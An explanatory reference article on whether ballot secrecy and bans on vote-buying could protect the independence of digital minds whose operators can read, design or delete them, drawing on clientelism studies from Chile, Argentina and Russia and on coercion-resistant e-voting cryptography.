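# Ballot secrecy and voter independence for digital minds whose creators can inspect, design or delete them

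## What do ballot secrecy and bans on vote-buying protect?

A digital mind is a mind that runs as software. The term covers emulations, which are computer models of individual human brains, and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that engineers build in other ways. Researchers disagree about whether any digital mind exists yet. None has a vote in any public election.

Every digital mind would have a creator, who sets its initial values and abilities, and an operator, who runs the hardware it exists on. Often the same company will be both. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) use "creator" for both an AI's original developer and whoever causes a particular instance of it to exist, so a customer who orders ten thousand copies of a mind shortly before an election is also a creator. Unlike a human voter's landlord or employer, someone could, as Bostrom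 and Shulman warn, create, imprison, copy, manipulate or kill digital minds inside a computer without anyone outside noticing.

In modern elections, ballot secrecy and laws against bribery and intimidation protect voter independence, which means that a vote expresses the voter's own judgement and no patron controls it. A patron is anyone who wants a person's vote and can reward or punish that person. Ballot secrecy prevents anyone but the voter from learning how they voted, and the laws make it a crime to pay for a vote or punish one. Legislators wrote these rules for human beings, whose thoughts nobody could read and whose convictions nobody could install. It is an open question how much the same rules would protect a voter whose mind runs on a patron's hardware.

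### Expert forecasts

For *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds, AI policy specialists, philosophers and professional forecasters. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about minds with a capacity to fare well or badly at least roughly as great as a human's. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that someone will have created such a mind was 20% by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100.

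Several questions concerned the world ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that it is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040. The median participant gave a 70% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would by then be consistently claiming civil rights, such as self-ownership, legal personhood or the vote. The median forecast was that 30% of human citizens would favour civil rights for digital minds, while 50% would favour basic protection from harm. Only one participant in ten expected a majority to favour civil rights.

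None of these figures is a forecast that a state will grant the vote. Caviola and Saad also caution that their participants probably include too many people who already think digital minds likely or important. Participants noted that companies have motives to train their systems not to claim rights, and may suppress demands for voting rights in particular. A creator's political influence could then begin well before any election. At the time of the survey, Caviola and Saad knew of no government or intergovernmental body with a plan for the arrival of digital minds.

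### From open voting to the Australian ballot

For most of the history of elections, people voted in public. They usually called out their choice, signed their names on a list of candidates, or cast a ballot that others could see or hear read aloud (Buchstein 2010, *Public Voting and Political Modernization*). Secret voting existed in ancient Greece and Rome, but public voting was still the norm in Europe and the United States well into the nineteenth century.

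Open voting let people who bribed voters check that they had voted as agreed. In Beverley, England, in 1868, the Conservative agent recorded voters' names and how much he had paid each of them, according to Papers on Parliament (2001), an Australian Senate series. Agents also "treated" voters by buying them drinks, and crowds fought at the polls. Threats, like bribes, relied on being able to see how people voted. Henry Chapman, a radical lawyer, watched Canadian employers intimidate their workers under open voting in 1834. Two decades later, as a legislator in the Australian colony of Victoria, he drafted provisions for a secret ballot.

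Chapman proposed that the government supply ballot papers listing every candidate and that voters strike out the names they did not want, according to the National Museum of Australia's *The ‘Australian ballot’*. At the polling place, an official marked the voter's name off the electoral roll and handed over a printed paper. The voter marked it unobserved in a separate compartment, then dropped it into a locked box watched by officials and scrutineers. The Museum of Australian Democracy's *Electoral Act 1856 (Vic)* records that the bill passed by a single vote on 13 March 1856, and Victorians first voted under it that September. South Australia enacted a similar law two weeks after Victoria's took effect. According to the Centre of Democracy's *South Australia introduced the secret ballot*, it left its ballot papers unnumbered so that nobody could match a paper to a name on the roll.

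Each of these details blocks one way of learning how someone voted. The compartment keeps onlookers from seeing the voter's choice, the box mixes the voter's paper with everyone else's, and the lack of a number prevents anyone from matching the paper to the roll. Uniform paper mattered just as much. Keeler and Smyth (2026) point out in *Secrecy and Verifiability* that where each party printed its own ballots, the size and style of the paper showed how a person was voting. Their strict definition of ballot secrecy requires that nobody, including the people who run the election, learns how a voter voted.

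Britain adopted secret voting in the Ballot Act, which received royal assent on 18 July 1872. The government promised that the Act would secure "the independence of the voter", as quoted in History Today's *Voting Before the Secret Ballot*. American states began adopting the secret ballot in 1888, calling it the "Australian ballot", and by about 1920 almost every democracy had a version of it.

### Why secrecy binds the voter too

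On 18 April 1872, the House of Commons debated whether voters should be free to waive ballot secrecy. An MP named Leatham proposed punishing any voter who displayed a marked ballot paper, and W. E. Forster, the minister in charge of the bill, supported him. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, Forster said the ballot would check bribery because a man who offered money would not know whether he had got what he paid for. It would also stop one man from pressing another to vote against his wishes. Forster said both effects depended on the law making it difficult, if not impossible, for a voter to prove how he had voted. Otherwise the voter would be "liable to be pressed just as much as at present", since a patron would demand the proof.

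Vernon Harcourt, a Liberal who supported the bill, thought this absurd. He said that the ballot was meant to let people vote as they pleased, openly or in secret, and that Forster now proposed to protect voters by imprisoning them for doing what they liked. He argued that if the problem was intimidation, Parliament should imprison the intimidator.

Harcourt was right that compulsory secrecy deprives people who have nothing to fear of the option to vote openly. But his alternative depends on somebody detecting and proving a threat, and a patron who can see the vote rarely needs to make one. Optional secrecy is also unstable because, as Uhrenfeldt (2020) notes in *An Open Democracy*, a coercer could force a voter to "choose" the open vote. British electoral law today addresses the danger by forbidding anyone to induce a voter to display a marked ballot paper.

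Forster wanted what cryptographers who design electronic voting systems call receipt-freeness. In a receipt-free system, a voter cannot prove to others how it voted, even if it wants to, so it cannot show a buyer that it voted as agreed. A system is coercion-resistant if a voter can cast its own choice without a coercer being able to tell whether it obeyed.

Such a voter can still tell others how they voted. John Stuart Mill, who preferred open voting because he regarded the vote as a public duty, observed in *Considerations on Representative Government* that a superior who asks a dependant about his vote will take silence or an evasive answer as proof of disobedience. The dependant is protected because he can lie and the superior cannot check. Uhrenfeldt considers a friend so truthful that her word about her vote is good evidence of it, and concludes that her vote is still not public, because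 nobody can verify it. That seems correct as a definition, but it does little to help a voter who cannot lie. If a creator built a digital mind that always answered truthfully, an ordinary polling booth would presumably protect it poorly, since the creator would only have to ask how it voted.

### A model of obedience

A simple model helps to separate what the different safeguards do. It is this reference's own and leaves out a good deal. Suppose a voter prefers one candidate and a patron demands a vote for another. Four quantities matter:

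- q1 is the chance, as the voter judges it, that the patron will punish it after it disobeys.
- q0 is the chance that the patron will punish it after it obeys, by mistake or out of spite.
- L is what the voter stands to lose if the patron punishes it.
- c is what it costs the voter to vote against its own preference, in the same units as L.

A voter that obeys bears c for certain and runs the risk q0 of losing L, so its expected cost is c + q0 × L. Disobedience has an expected cost of q1 × L. The voter therefore obeys when q1 × L is greater than c + q0 × L, which rearranges to:

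(q1 − q0) × L > c

The difference q1 − q0 is the monitoring gap, or how much more likely punishment is after disobeying than after obeying. The same formula applies to bribes, where L is the payment on offer and the punishment is the patron's refusal to pay.

A voter's reason to obey a patron depends on the gap between q1 and q0, not on how harsh the patron is overall. For example, if a landlord evicts half his tenants after every election, however they voted, q1 and q0 are both 0.5. He does a great deal of harm, but his tenants have no reason to vote as he wants because their votes don't change their chance of eviction.

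For a voter with c = 10 and L = 1,000, the break-even gap is c divided by L, or 0.01. If the patron has little evidence beyond rumour and the gap is 0.005, disobeying adds 5 to the voter's expected loss. That is less than 10, so the voter follows its own preference. If the patron can see every vote and always punishes disobedience, and only disobedience, the gap is 1. Disobeying then adds 1,000 to the expected loss, and the voter obeys. The table adds three variations.

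| Situation | Gap | L | c | Gap × L | Votes the patron's way? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | 0.005 | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Patron sees the vote | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Patron sees the vote but can do little about it | 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Secret ballot, ten times as much to lose | 0.005 | 10,000 | 10 | 50 | Yes |
| Voter already wants what the patron wants | 0 | 1,000 | −10 | 0 | Yes |

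Ballot secrecy keeps a patron from learning which voters disobeyed him. He remains as rich and powerful as before, but he can't single those voters out for punishment.

Bans on bribes and reprisals lower L by reducing what a patron can lawfully give or take away. They also deter some patrons from punishing anyone, which would lower the gap as well, but the model ignores this. Social conditions can keep L low without any law. When a House of Commons committee asked Alexis de Tocqueville in 1835 about voting in the United States, he replied that Americans had little wish to hide their votes, since hardly anyone there had favours worth seeking or enough power to be feared. Buchstein, who recounts this testimony, also summarises the political scientist Stein Rokkan's view that modern elections freed the voter's decision from sanctions and financial rewards, either by outlawing corruption or by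 introducing the ballot. In the model, a reformer can lower either factor on the left-hand side.

Ballot secrecy and bans on vote-buying do not stop someone from designing a voter's preferences. Nineteenth-century reformers had no reason to address this, because a landlord could argue with a tenant or flatter him but could not decide what he would believe. The law could therefore take the voter's preference as given and concentrate on preventing threats and payments from changing how he voted.

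A digital mind's creator and operator could change all three terms in the model. The literature on digital minds describes the powers they would use, but applying those powers to the model is an inference. Inspection widens the gap between q1 and q0. An operator that can read a mind's memory of its vote doesn't need an agent at the polling place, so q1 − q0 can approach 1 even if officials guard the ballot box well.

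Deletion raises L, which shrinks the break-even gap, so secrecy that protects a voter threatened with a fine may not protect one threatened with deletion. If a voter puts the loss at 1,000,000 and c is still 10, it will obey once the gap exceeds 0.00001. Some participants in Caviola and Saad's survey thought that certain digital minds might not care about being switched off, and L could be small for such minds. But whether a mind cares about being deleted may depend on its creator.

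A creator who gives a mind the preferences the creator wants makes c negative, as in the last row of the table. The mind then votes the creator's way without monitoring or threats, even if the ballot is perfectly secret. A ban on bribery does not apply, because no money changes hands. Bostrom and Shulman hold that giving AIs specific motivations is not generally wrong in itself, but they write that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, societies must either modify the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of such minds.

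## How well has the secret ballot protected dependent voters?

A digital mind would depend on its operator to keep existing. No human voter depends on anyone so completely, but many have relied on a landlord for a home, an employer for wages or a political party for food. Economists and political scientists have studied how such people voted once the ballot became secret, and how their patrons responded.

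### Landlords and tenants in Chile

Chile adopted an effective secret ballot only in 1958, late enough for researchers to compare detailed election returns with farm censuses. Many of its large estates kept *inquilinos*, permanent workers who lived on the land. Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, describe how landlords controlled these workers' votes. Only literate people could register, so landlords taught their workers to sign their names, registered them and went with them to the polls. Each party issued its own ballot papers. A worker who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, which made it fairly easy to find out how he had voted.

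The landlord's main threat was eviction. Evicted families joined the migrant labourers, and most inquilinos probably preferred life on the estate. Baland and Robinson built a model to explain why an ordinary job gives an employer this kind of power. A landlord can see the harvest but not how hard each man works, so he pays more than the worker could earn elsewhere to make the job worth keeping. Economists call the extra a rent. The landlord can also threaten to withdraw the rent over a vote, and the threat costs him little. He can therefore supply votes to a party more cheaply than the party could buy them from individual self-employed people. In terms of the obedience model, the job created the loss L and the party-issued ballot created the monitoring gap.

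A law of 31 May 1958 replaced the party papers with a single official ballot listing every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 communes, the smallest electoral districts. The vote share of the right-wing parties, which landowners traditionally supported, fell by 30.3 percentage points where inquilinos were more numerous than in the median commune, and by 16.2 points in the other communes. The 14.1-point difference is a rough estimate of what the right lost because landlords could no longer check votes. In the province of Colchagua, the right's vote share fell from 70.2% to 22.5%.

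A more careful statistical analysis found a similar pattern. In 1957, where inquilinos' share of the voters was 14 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the right's expected vote share was 6.1 points higher. By 1965 that association had disappeared.

The estimate has weaknesses. Baland and Robinson did not know how many inquilinos had registered or how any individual voted, so they tried six sets of assumptions about registration. Their results were weaker when they allowed each province to follow its own trend. In 1961, three years after the reform, the effect was smaller and not consistently significant. They had expected politics to take time to adjust. Workers may also have needed an election or two before they trusted the new ballot, but election returns cannot show whether they did.

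Land prices provide a separate test. If buying an estate brought control of its workers' votes, buyers would have paid more for the land, and the secret ballot should have lowered its price. Baland and Robinson later collected weekly land prices from August 1956 to December 1960. Bengtsson (2024) reports that prices fell especially sharply after the reform in regions with more inquilinos.

Some of the changes credited to Chile's reform may still have had other causes. In *From Open to Secret Ballot*, Aidt and Jensen studied ballot reform in Western Europe and the American states. They argue that rising incomes, urban growth and better education were already undermining vote buying, and that this led to the adoption of secret voting. If so, voters in countries that adopt the secret ballot have often already begun to gain independence for other reasons. Comparing communes within Chile controls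 for the national trend, but tenant-farming districts may still have been changing faster than the rest. Even so, the Chilean results are hard to explain unless secrecy caused much of the change.

### Brokers and repeated bargains in Argentina

A patron who can no longer see the ballot can look for other evidence of how someone voted. Argentina's Peronist party relied on local organisers, or brokers, who gave out food and other goods and tried to work out how the recipients voted. In *Perverse Accountability*, Stokes (2005) uses the title phrase to describe parties holding voters to account, a reversal of the usual roles.

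Argentines voted in a closed booth and put their ballot in an opaque envelope, but the parties printed the ballots. One Peronist organiser told Stokes and her colleagues that the party hired taxis to take people to the polls. Party workers gave the passengers ballots in the taxi and put them straight into the queue so that nobody could give them a different one. A determined voter could still swap ballots inside the booth. Brokers also lived among the people they canvassed and knew their jobs, families and opinions. Another organiser claimed she could tell that a neighbour had voted against the party if he couldn't look her in the eye.

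Such evidence is weak, and in a single election it would not sustain a trade. The voter could take the food and vote as she liked, and the party, foreseeing this, would give her nothing. Stokes's model shows why repeated elections change the outcome. Suppose the party detects a vote against it with probability p, and then never gives that voter anything again. Let b be the value of the reward and β the weight the voter puts on the next election relative to this one, between 0 and 1. A voter who prefers the other party will keep selling her vote if:

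λ × b ≥ c, where λ = pβ / (1 − β + pβ)

A voter's loss c from voting against her own preference depends on her politics. If the party offering the reward stands at x₁ on a political scale, its rival at x₂ and the voter at x, then c = (x₂ − x₁)(x − x*), where x* is the midpoint between the parties. The party therefore needs the smallest reward to buy the votes of people who only slightly prefer its rival, especially when the parties are close together.

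In this model λ takes the place of the monitoring gap, and it can be much larger than the chance of detection in any one election:

| Weight on the next election (β) | λ if p = 0.01 | λ if p = 0.1 | λ if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

Consider a voter with β = 0.9 who values the reward at 20. If the party catches one defection in ten, she will sell her vote as long as c is no more than about 9.5. If it catches every defection, that limit rises only to 18. A broker who sees one vote in ten therefore has more than half as much influence over her as a broker who sees every vote.

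Stokes tested the theory with a survey of 1,920 voters in three provinces in December 2001 and January 2002. Only 7% said they had received goods from a party in the recent campaign, although 44% said parties had handed out goods in their neighbourhood. Many recipients probably did not admit it. People in smaller towns, where neighbours know more about each other, were more likely to report receiving goods and to say the goods had influenced them.

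The ballot papers provide the most direct evidence on monitoring. About 15% of respondents had voted with a ballot that a party worker gave them. Stokes estimated that a very poor woman who supported the Peronists had a 13% chance of both receiving goods and saying that they influenced her vote if a party worker had supplied her ballot, and a 7% chance if she had taken one in the booth. The uncertainty ranges for these figures overlap. Party workers might also have given ballots mainly to people who would have voted for their party anyway, although Stokes doubts this because organisers said they concentrated on the undecided.

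### Paying people to vote, or to stay at home

Stokes's theory does not easily explain who got the food. In her model, the party should spend nothing on its own supporters, because they will vote for it anyway. Yet nearly 60% of recipients called the Peronists a "good" party, and Peronist sympathisers were more likely than others to receive something. Stokes suggests that some people who answered "good" were close to indifferent, or that the gift had improved their opinion of the party.

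In *Vote Buying or Turnout Buying?*, Nichter (2008) offers another explanation. A party can pay supporters who might not otherwise vote, and it only has to check that they turned up. The secret ballot doesn't hide turnout, because officials mark each voter's name off the roll and anyone outside the polling place can see who goes in. Nichter argues that much of what scholars call vote buying may be turnout buying, and that Stokes's own data fit his account better than hers, though he accepts that parties do both.

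In Nichter's model, parties reward their strong supporters. One result from Stokes's survey does not fit this well, since only 10% of people who received goods rated the Peronists "very good", compared with 31% of those who received nothing. But respondents were asked only whether the goods had influenced their votes, not what the party had wanted in return, so the survey cannot cleanly separate vote buying from turnout buying.

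If Nichter is right, the party was buying turnout, and many of these voters chose the party they already preferred. The secret ballot would then have protected their choice better than Stokes's account implies.

Under a secret ballot, paying people to stay at home does more damage to voter independence than paying them to switch votes. Suppose a voter would need at least 10 to give up her preferred vote, and a patron offers her 100 to vote for his candidate. If the monitoring gap is 0.005, meaning that obeying raises her chance of being paid by only that much, the offer adds just 0.5 to the value of obeying, and she ignores it. If he offers the same 100 for staying at home, he can check almost perfectly whether she did, so she has a strong reason to accept. The patron gains less when a rival's supporter abstains than when she switches, because abstaining takes a vote from the rival without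 adding one to his own side, but he can enforce the bargain.

New York seems to have gone through this change after it introduced the secret ballot. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption*, Cox and Kousser (1981) examined the state's turnout from 1870 to 1916 and systematically studied newspaper election stories. According to Guenther's summary, stories from the time of the reform mentioned less vote buying and more payments to politically unaligned voters to stay at home. Guenther also cites a 1995 study by Jac Heckelman, who found that falls in turnout elsewhere closely followed the adoption of the secret ballot.

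Neither kind of evidence measures bribery directly. Newspapers could report only the payments that someone noticed and was willing to describe. Turnout could fall because parties were paying opponents to stay away, or because they had stopped paying supporters to vote. Cox and Kousser concluded that the detailed record supported neither existing explanation for the decline in northern turnout, and proposed a combination of the two.

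Parties that pay for turnout also have to check that their brokers are getting people to vote. *Parties, Brokers, and Voter Mobilization*, by Larreguy, Marshall and Querubín, compared Mexican precincts that had different numbers of polling stations for reasons unrelated to how people there voted. More stations give a party more detailed information about how its brokers performed, and the party can use it without knowing how any individual voted. Where parties could monitor brokers better, turnout was higher and both the National Action Party and the Institutional Revolutionary Party won more votes.

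### Employers in Russia

Employers remain useful to politicians under a secret ballot because they already have authority over their workers and can withhold benefits from them. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2014), in *Political Machines at Work*, surveyed employers and workers around Russia's 2011 parliamentary election. Just under a quarter of employers had engaged in some form of political mobilisation, and large firms and firms that depended on state money were especially likely to do so. In a later paper, Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi estimated that the practice reached up to 25% of all employed voters.

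These surveys show how often employers applied pressure, but not whether it changed votes. In the later paper, Reuter and colleagues argued that employers should be more effective brokers than party activists, but knew of no previous study of how well employer pressure worked. *Vote Mobilization at Work* adds evidence that employer pressure helps get Russian workers to the polls.

The Russian case also shows that a patron may itself depend on a more powerful patron. A firm's manager with no interest in politics might still press the staff to vote because the state can cut off the firm's money. Safeguards designed for employers acting on their own account would not address pressure that starts with the state.

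Publicity can restrain employers somewhat. *Vote Mobilization at Work* reports that most Russians disapprove of workplace mobilisation, so politicians who use it lose some support among the general public. It also finds that the practice is less common where the media are freer and people are more likely to find out. The secret ballot does not protect workers' other political activity. Baland and Robinson point out that an employer can still threaten to dismiss people for joining a union or a demonstration, because he can see them do it.

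### Voters who doubt the ballot is secret

A voter decides whether to obey before she knows whether the patron will find out, so her choice depends on how large she believes the monitoring gap is. Suppose she has 1,000 to lose and values voting for her own preference at 10. If the gap is 0.005 but she believes it is 0.05, she will obey, because she expects to lose 50 by disobeying instead of 5, even though the ballot is just as secret.

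Many Argentines doubted that their votes were secret. In 2003 Stokes and her colleagues asked 2,000 people in four provinces whether party operatives could find out how someone in their neighbourhood had voted, even though the vote was secret. Of these, 37% said yes, 51% said no and 12% didn't know. A different survey measured gifts, so Stokes could not check whether the people who doubted the ballot's secrecy were also the people who sold their votes.

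A party can build a reputation for knowing how people vote without seeing any ballots. A woman in a small city in Córdoba province told Stokes that people at a Peronist office had said her cousin voted for a politician from the rival Radical party. She asked her cousin, who confirmed it. The party may have had an informer or known the cousin's politics. Brokers who know a neighbourhood well will often guess correctly, and each correct guess makes the next threat more believable. If people then obey, the party never has to show that it could have caught them.

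Voters who suspected that their ballots were not secret have sometimes been right. Baland and Robinson cite research on France before 1913, where voting was officially secret but the colour, size and thickness of ballot papers often revealed how people had voted. Election officials could pass this information to local notables, who were often the voters' landlords or employers. In New Jersey, some of the first voting machines, introduced in 1890, made clicks that revealed to nearby party officials which candidate a voter had selected, according to a history that Stokes cites.

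Reformers therefore have to make the ballot secret and give voters good reason to believe that it is. If voters doubt that a secret ballot is secret, a patron can still control them by bluffing. If they trust a ballot that isn't secret, they will vote freely, face punishment they did not expect, and be unlikely to trust the ballot again.

### What carries over to digital minds

Secrecy weakened patrons most in places like rural Chile, where they had checked obedience by seeing how people voted. It did less where patrons could reward turnout or abstention, or where voters doubted that their choices were hidden. None of these studies was about digital minds, so applying their findings to a mind and its operator is an inference.

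Digital minds would probably depend on their operators in the way that gave Chilean landlords their power. An inquilino had much to lose because life off the estate was worse. Baland and Robinson suggest that landlord-style control is harder in cities, partly because workers there may have better alternatives. By the same reasoning, a mind that only one company could run would, like the inquilino, have more to fear from its operator than a mind that could easily move to another company's hardware.

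Stokes's repeated bargain could be even stronger for a digital mind, which might expect to depend on the same operator through dozens of elections and care about the last almost as much as the first. With β at 0.99, a 1% chance of detection makes λ about 0.5. Small leaks in ballot secrecy could therefore let the operator control how such a mind votes, even though they would hardly matter to a voter who expected to leave soon.

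A digital mind's turnout would be at least as visible as a person's. If the mind had to send its vote over its operator's network, the operator would probably know that it had voted, even if encryption hid the choice. The operator could also pause the mind until the polls closed, so it would not need to pay the mind to abstain.

Chile's land market suggests a further danger, that an operator controlling the votes of the minds it runs would have a reason to run more of them. In Baland and Robinson's model, landlords who can sell their workers' votes want more workers and more land than farming alone would justify. An operator might be able to add voters just by copying a mind, without having to find and house each one as a landlord did.

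Monitoring voters takes labour, which limits what parties can do. One Peronist organiser had about 40 voters to look after and ten bags of food to give them. Stokes suggests that parties with middle-class supporters rely less on such methods partly because they would have to pay middle-class monitors more. An operator of digital minds could presumably automate the monitoring and search the records of thousands of minds at once.

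Publicity might also protect digital minds less than it protects Russian workers, who can complain to their families or a journalist. An operator may control every channel a mind has to the outside world.

The Chilean result also depended on workers having political preferences that their landlords had not created. If creators designed digital voters to favour the creators' candidate, the vote would not shift after a ballot reform. A researcher who compared elections before and after the reform, as Baland and Robinson did, might then wrongly conclude that nobody had been controlling the voters.

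## Can a voter hide its vote from someone who reads its memory?

Chile's landlords lost much of their control over votes because the official ballot paper hid each voter's choice and the landlords had no other reliable way to learn it. An operator that can read a digital mind's memory can usually learn its vote there, because the mind will remember how it voted. The nearest problem that researchers have studied closely is coercion in internet voting, where a coercer may stand behind the voter, demand her passwords or cast her vote himself. Cryptographers have worked on this problem since the 1990s and have defined what a voter must be able to hide.

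### Receipts and coercion

Electronic elections should let outsiders check the count, so many designs publish the encrypted ballots. In one common design, each voter encrypts a choice, signs it with a private key and posts it on a public bulletin board. A series of servers then shuffles and decrypts the ballots so that nobody can match a decrypted vote to its sender. This hides the vote from strangers, but a coercer can give the voter a ready-made encrypted vote for his candidate and then look for it on the board, as Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson point out in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (2005).

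In *Receipt-Free Secret-Ballot Elections*, Tuinstra and Benaloh (1994) had already identified the general problem in earlier protocols, which let people verify a secret-ballot count but also gave voters a receipt that could prove to someone else how they had voted. An ordinary polling booth gives the voter "plausible deniability", so she can take a bribe and still vote as she likes. Encryption alone does not restore this protection, because voters may reveal their own selections in return for a bribe or under threat, as Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) note in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*. Preventing receipts also proved hard. According to Juels and colleagues, later cryptographers showed that Tuinstra and Benaloh's own scheme was not receipt-free.

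Juels and colleagues list three ways to coerce a voter even in a receipt-free system. The coercer can order her to submit randomly composed ballot material, which will probably replace the vote she wanted to cast, though neither of them may know which candidate it favours. A party could use this tactic in a district where most voters oppose it. He can also order her not to vote, then check the list of people who voted. Or he can demand her private key, confirm that it is genuine and vote in her place. Juels and colleagues call a system coercion-resistant if the coercer cannot tell whether she complied with any such demand, even if he has corrupted a minority of the authorities who count the votes.

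### How much can a coercer learn?

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt put a number on this protection in *A Game-Based Definition of Coercion Resistance and Its Applications* (2012). Qiao, Arapinis and Zacharias (2026) adopt their definition in *On the Necessity of Pre-agreed Secrets for Thwarting Last-minute Coercion*. It compares a voter who blindly follows the coercer's instructions with one who uses a counter-strategy to evade him. A system is δ-coercion-resistant if some counter-strategy meets two conditions, whatever the coercer does:

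- The voter achieves her own goal, such as having her real choice counted, with overwhelming probability.
- The coercer can distinguish evasion from obedience with an advantage of no more than δ, a number between 0 and 1.

The coercer's advantage is how much more often he accuses voters who evade than voters who obey. If he punishes everyone he accuses, this advantage equals the monitoring gap, q1 − q0, in the obedience model, and δ is the largest gap the system allows. A voter who would lose 1,000 if punished and values voting her own preference at 10 can ignore the threat as long as δ is below 0.01.

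No system that publishes results can guarantee a δ of zero. If a coercer demands a vote for an unpopular candidate who then receives none, he knows the voter disobeyed. Küsters and colleagues therefore compare real systems with an ideal one in which the coercer sees only the result. How much he learns from the result depends on the number of other voters, the number of options and how popular each option is.

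This residual leak could matter to a digital mind. Suppose n other voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a coin, and a patron punishes the remaining voter whenever his candidate gets n/2 votes or fewer. The monitoring gap is then about √(2/(πn)), or 0.08 for 100 other voters, 0.008 for 10,000 and 0.0008 for a million. With 10,000 other voters, a voter who stands to lose 1,000 can ignore the patron, because 0.008 × 1,000 is 8, which is less than 10. But a mind that valued its survival at 1,000,000 would obey even among a million others, because 0.0008 × 1,000,000 is 800.

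That result is close to a worst case. A real patron would not know others' likely votes so exactly, which would shrink the gap. He would also have to punish obedient voters about half the time, and few operators would want to delete minds that obeyed. Still, officials might have to avoid publishing results for small districts where digital minds vote.

### Fake credentials

Juels and colleagues proposed a method that gives the voter something false to hand over. It works as follows:

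1. The registrar checks the voter's identity and gives her a random secret, called a credential, over a channel that nobody can tap. The registrar also publishes an encrypted copy of the credential beside her name.
2. If a coercer demands the credential, she makes up another random string and gives him that. If he wants to watch her vote, she uses the fake credential in front of him.
3. When she is alone, she encrypts her real choice together with her real credential and posts the ballot anonymously.
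4. The authorities shuffle the ballots and compare the hidden credential in each with the encrypted list, without learning which voter it belongs to. They discard every ballot whose credential is not on the list.

The coercer cannot test the credential he has received, because no public record shows which credentials are valid. He learns how many ballots the authorities discarded, but he can't tell whose they were as long as other people also post invalid ballots. He cannot enforce abstention either, because he can't tell whether the voter used her real credential to vote.

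The method works only if nobody interferes with registration and the voter has an anonymous channel at some point during the election. Juels and colleagues consider that channel necessary for any coercion-resistant system, because a coercer who can see who took part can punish people for voting. In their original method, the work of counting also grows with the square of the number of voters. Qiao and colleagues report that other cryptographers have since found a statistical leak in the method, and that the known repair makes counting require even more computation.

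*TRIP* (Merino, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) issues the credentials on paper. The voter leaves all electronic devices outside and enters a booth containing a kiosk and a stack of envelopes, each printed with a random code. To make a real credential, the kiosk prints a code, the voter picks and scans an envelope, and the kiosk prints two more codes. To make a fake one, she scans the envelope first and the kiosk then prints all three codes together. The order matters because the kiosk's first code is a commitment, and the kiosk can forge the proof that a credential is real only if it reads the envelope before making that commitment.

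Once the voter leaves the booth, the two printed credentials look alike. She can tell them apart by the order of printing, which only she saw, and by a pen mark whose meaning only she knows. Merino and colleagues tested a mock registration on 41 doctoral students, and 42.5% of participants gave it a B or higher for usability. Human voters can apparently manage the procedure, but it relies on nobody else being able to read their memories.

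### Voting again

Re-voting protects people in a simpler way. A voter has one credential and may vote more than once, but only her last ballot counts. She can obey a coercer while he watches and replace the vote after he leaves. She does not have to invent a credential or lie about it, but the method fails if the coercer stays with her until voting closes.

She also has to hide that she voted again. A system called DeVoS divides the voting period into rounds, and a trusted party re-encrypts the old ballots of people who did not vote in each round. A coercer then can't tell a new vote from a disguised copy of an old one. But DeVoS is not receipt-free, according to Qiao and colleagues, so a voter can still sell her vote if she wants to.

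In 2024 Giustolisi and colleagues proposed Loki, a re-voting system meant to protect voters even if the coercer stays until voting closes. It uses a voter's ballot history in place of a secret credential. The voter and a trusted server both keep a list of which of her earlier ballots she cast freely, and she sends an encrypted copy of it with each new ballot. If a coercer is present, she sends a false list instead, so the server ignores that ballot.

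Qiao and colleagues found that a coercer can often guess the voter's history, because most people vote only once. In Estonia's 2021 local election, 95.47% of online voters did so. Using those figures, Qiao and colleagues calculated that a coercer with time to submit three ballots would override the voter's choice at least 80.53% of the time. After the server accepts one of the coercer's ballots, the voter no longer knows her recorded history, so the server will probably reject her later votes.

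### Why the voter needs a secret

Qiao and colleagues then proved that the problem is not specific to Loki. They consider systems that try to do two things at once. Such systems protect a voter whose only moment of privacy may come at any time during the voting period, including before the coercer arrives. They also avoid any long, unique secret that the voter and the authorities agree on beforehand. The proof shows that no system in a large class can do both. A system belongs to the class if it meets five conditions:

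- Each ballot carries a signal that a voting server uses to decide whether the voter cast it freely.
- If a voter casts several valid ballots, the last one counts.
- The server always accepts a first signal that the voter has generated honestly.
- The public check of the count succeeds when voters have followed the normal procedure for making ballots.
- Whether the server accepts a voter's signal depends only on the records for that voter.

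The theorem also assumes that voters have a real chance of voting at each of the first two moments of the election. Qiao and colleagues include systems without signals by treating the signal as blank and always acceptable, and they believe that every known protocol designed to resist coercion meets the five conditions. The theorem might not cover a future system that counted repeated votes by some other rule.

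The proof starts from the fact that, without an agreed secret, the coercer can use public information to reconstruct everything the voter begins with. He also has her signing key, so he can produce the same kind of opening signal that she would. The outcome then depends on how the server treats a second opening signal after it has accepted one.

If the server is likely enough to accept a second ballot in the voter's name, the coercer lets her vote first and then casts his own ballot, which counts because it is the last. If the server is likely to reject a second ballot, he votes first, and the server rejects the one she casts later when she is alone. Every system must either accept or reject second ballots often enough for at least one of these attacks to work. The coercer doesn't need to learn how she wanted to vote, because he prevents her real choice from counting.

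To avoid the result, designers must either guarantee every voter some private time at the end of the election or give her a secret in advance. Qiao and colleagues repaired Loki by replacing the voting history with a random credential like the one Juels and colleagues used. They proved that the repaired system resists coercion if the server is honest and nobody can eavesdrop on registration.

### When the operator can read the secret

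The theorem concerns a coercer who does not know the voter's secrets. Qiao and colleagues do not discuss digital minds, so what follows is an inference from their definitions.

An operator that reads the whole state of a digital mind sees the real credential, the fake one and the memory of which is which, so the mind cannot pass off the fake one as real. TRIP's paper credentials would not help, because the operator could find the order of printing in the mind's memory of the booth. TRIP also lets voters who cannot conceal a credential delegate their vote to a political party while in the booth, but the operator could read the mind's memory of which party it chose.

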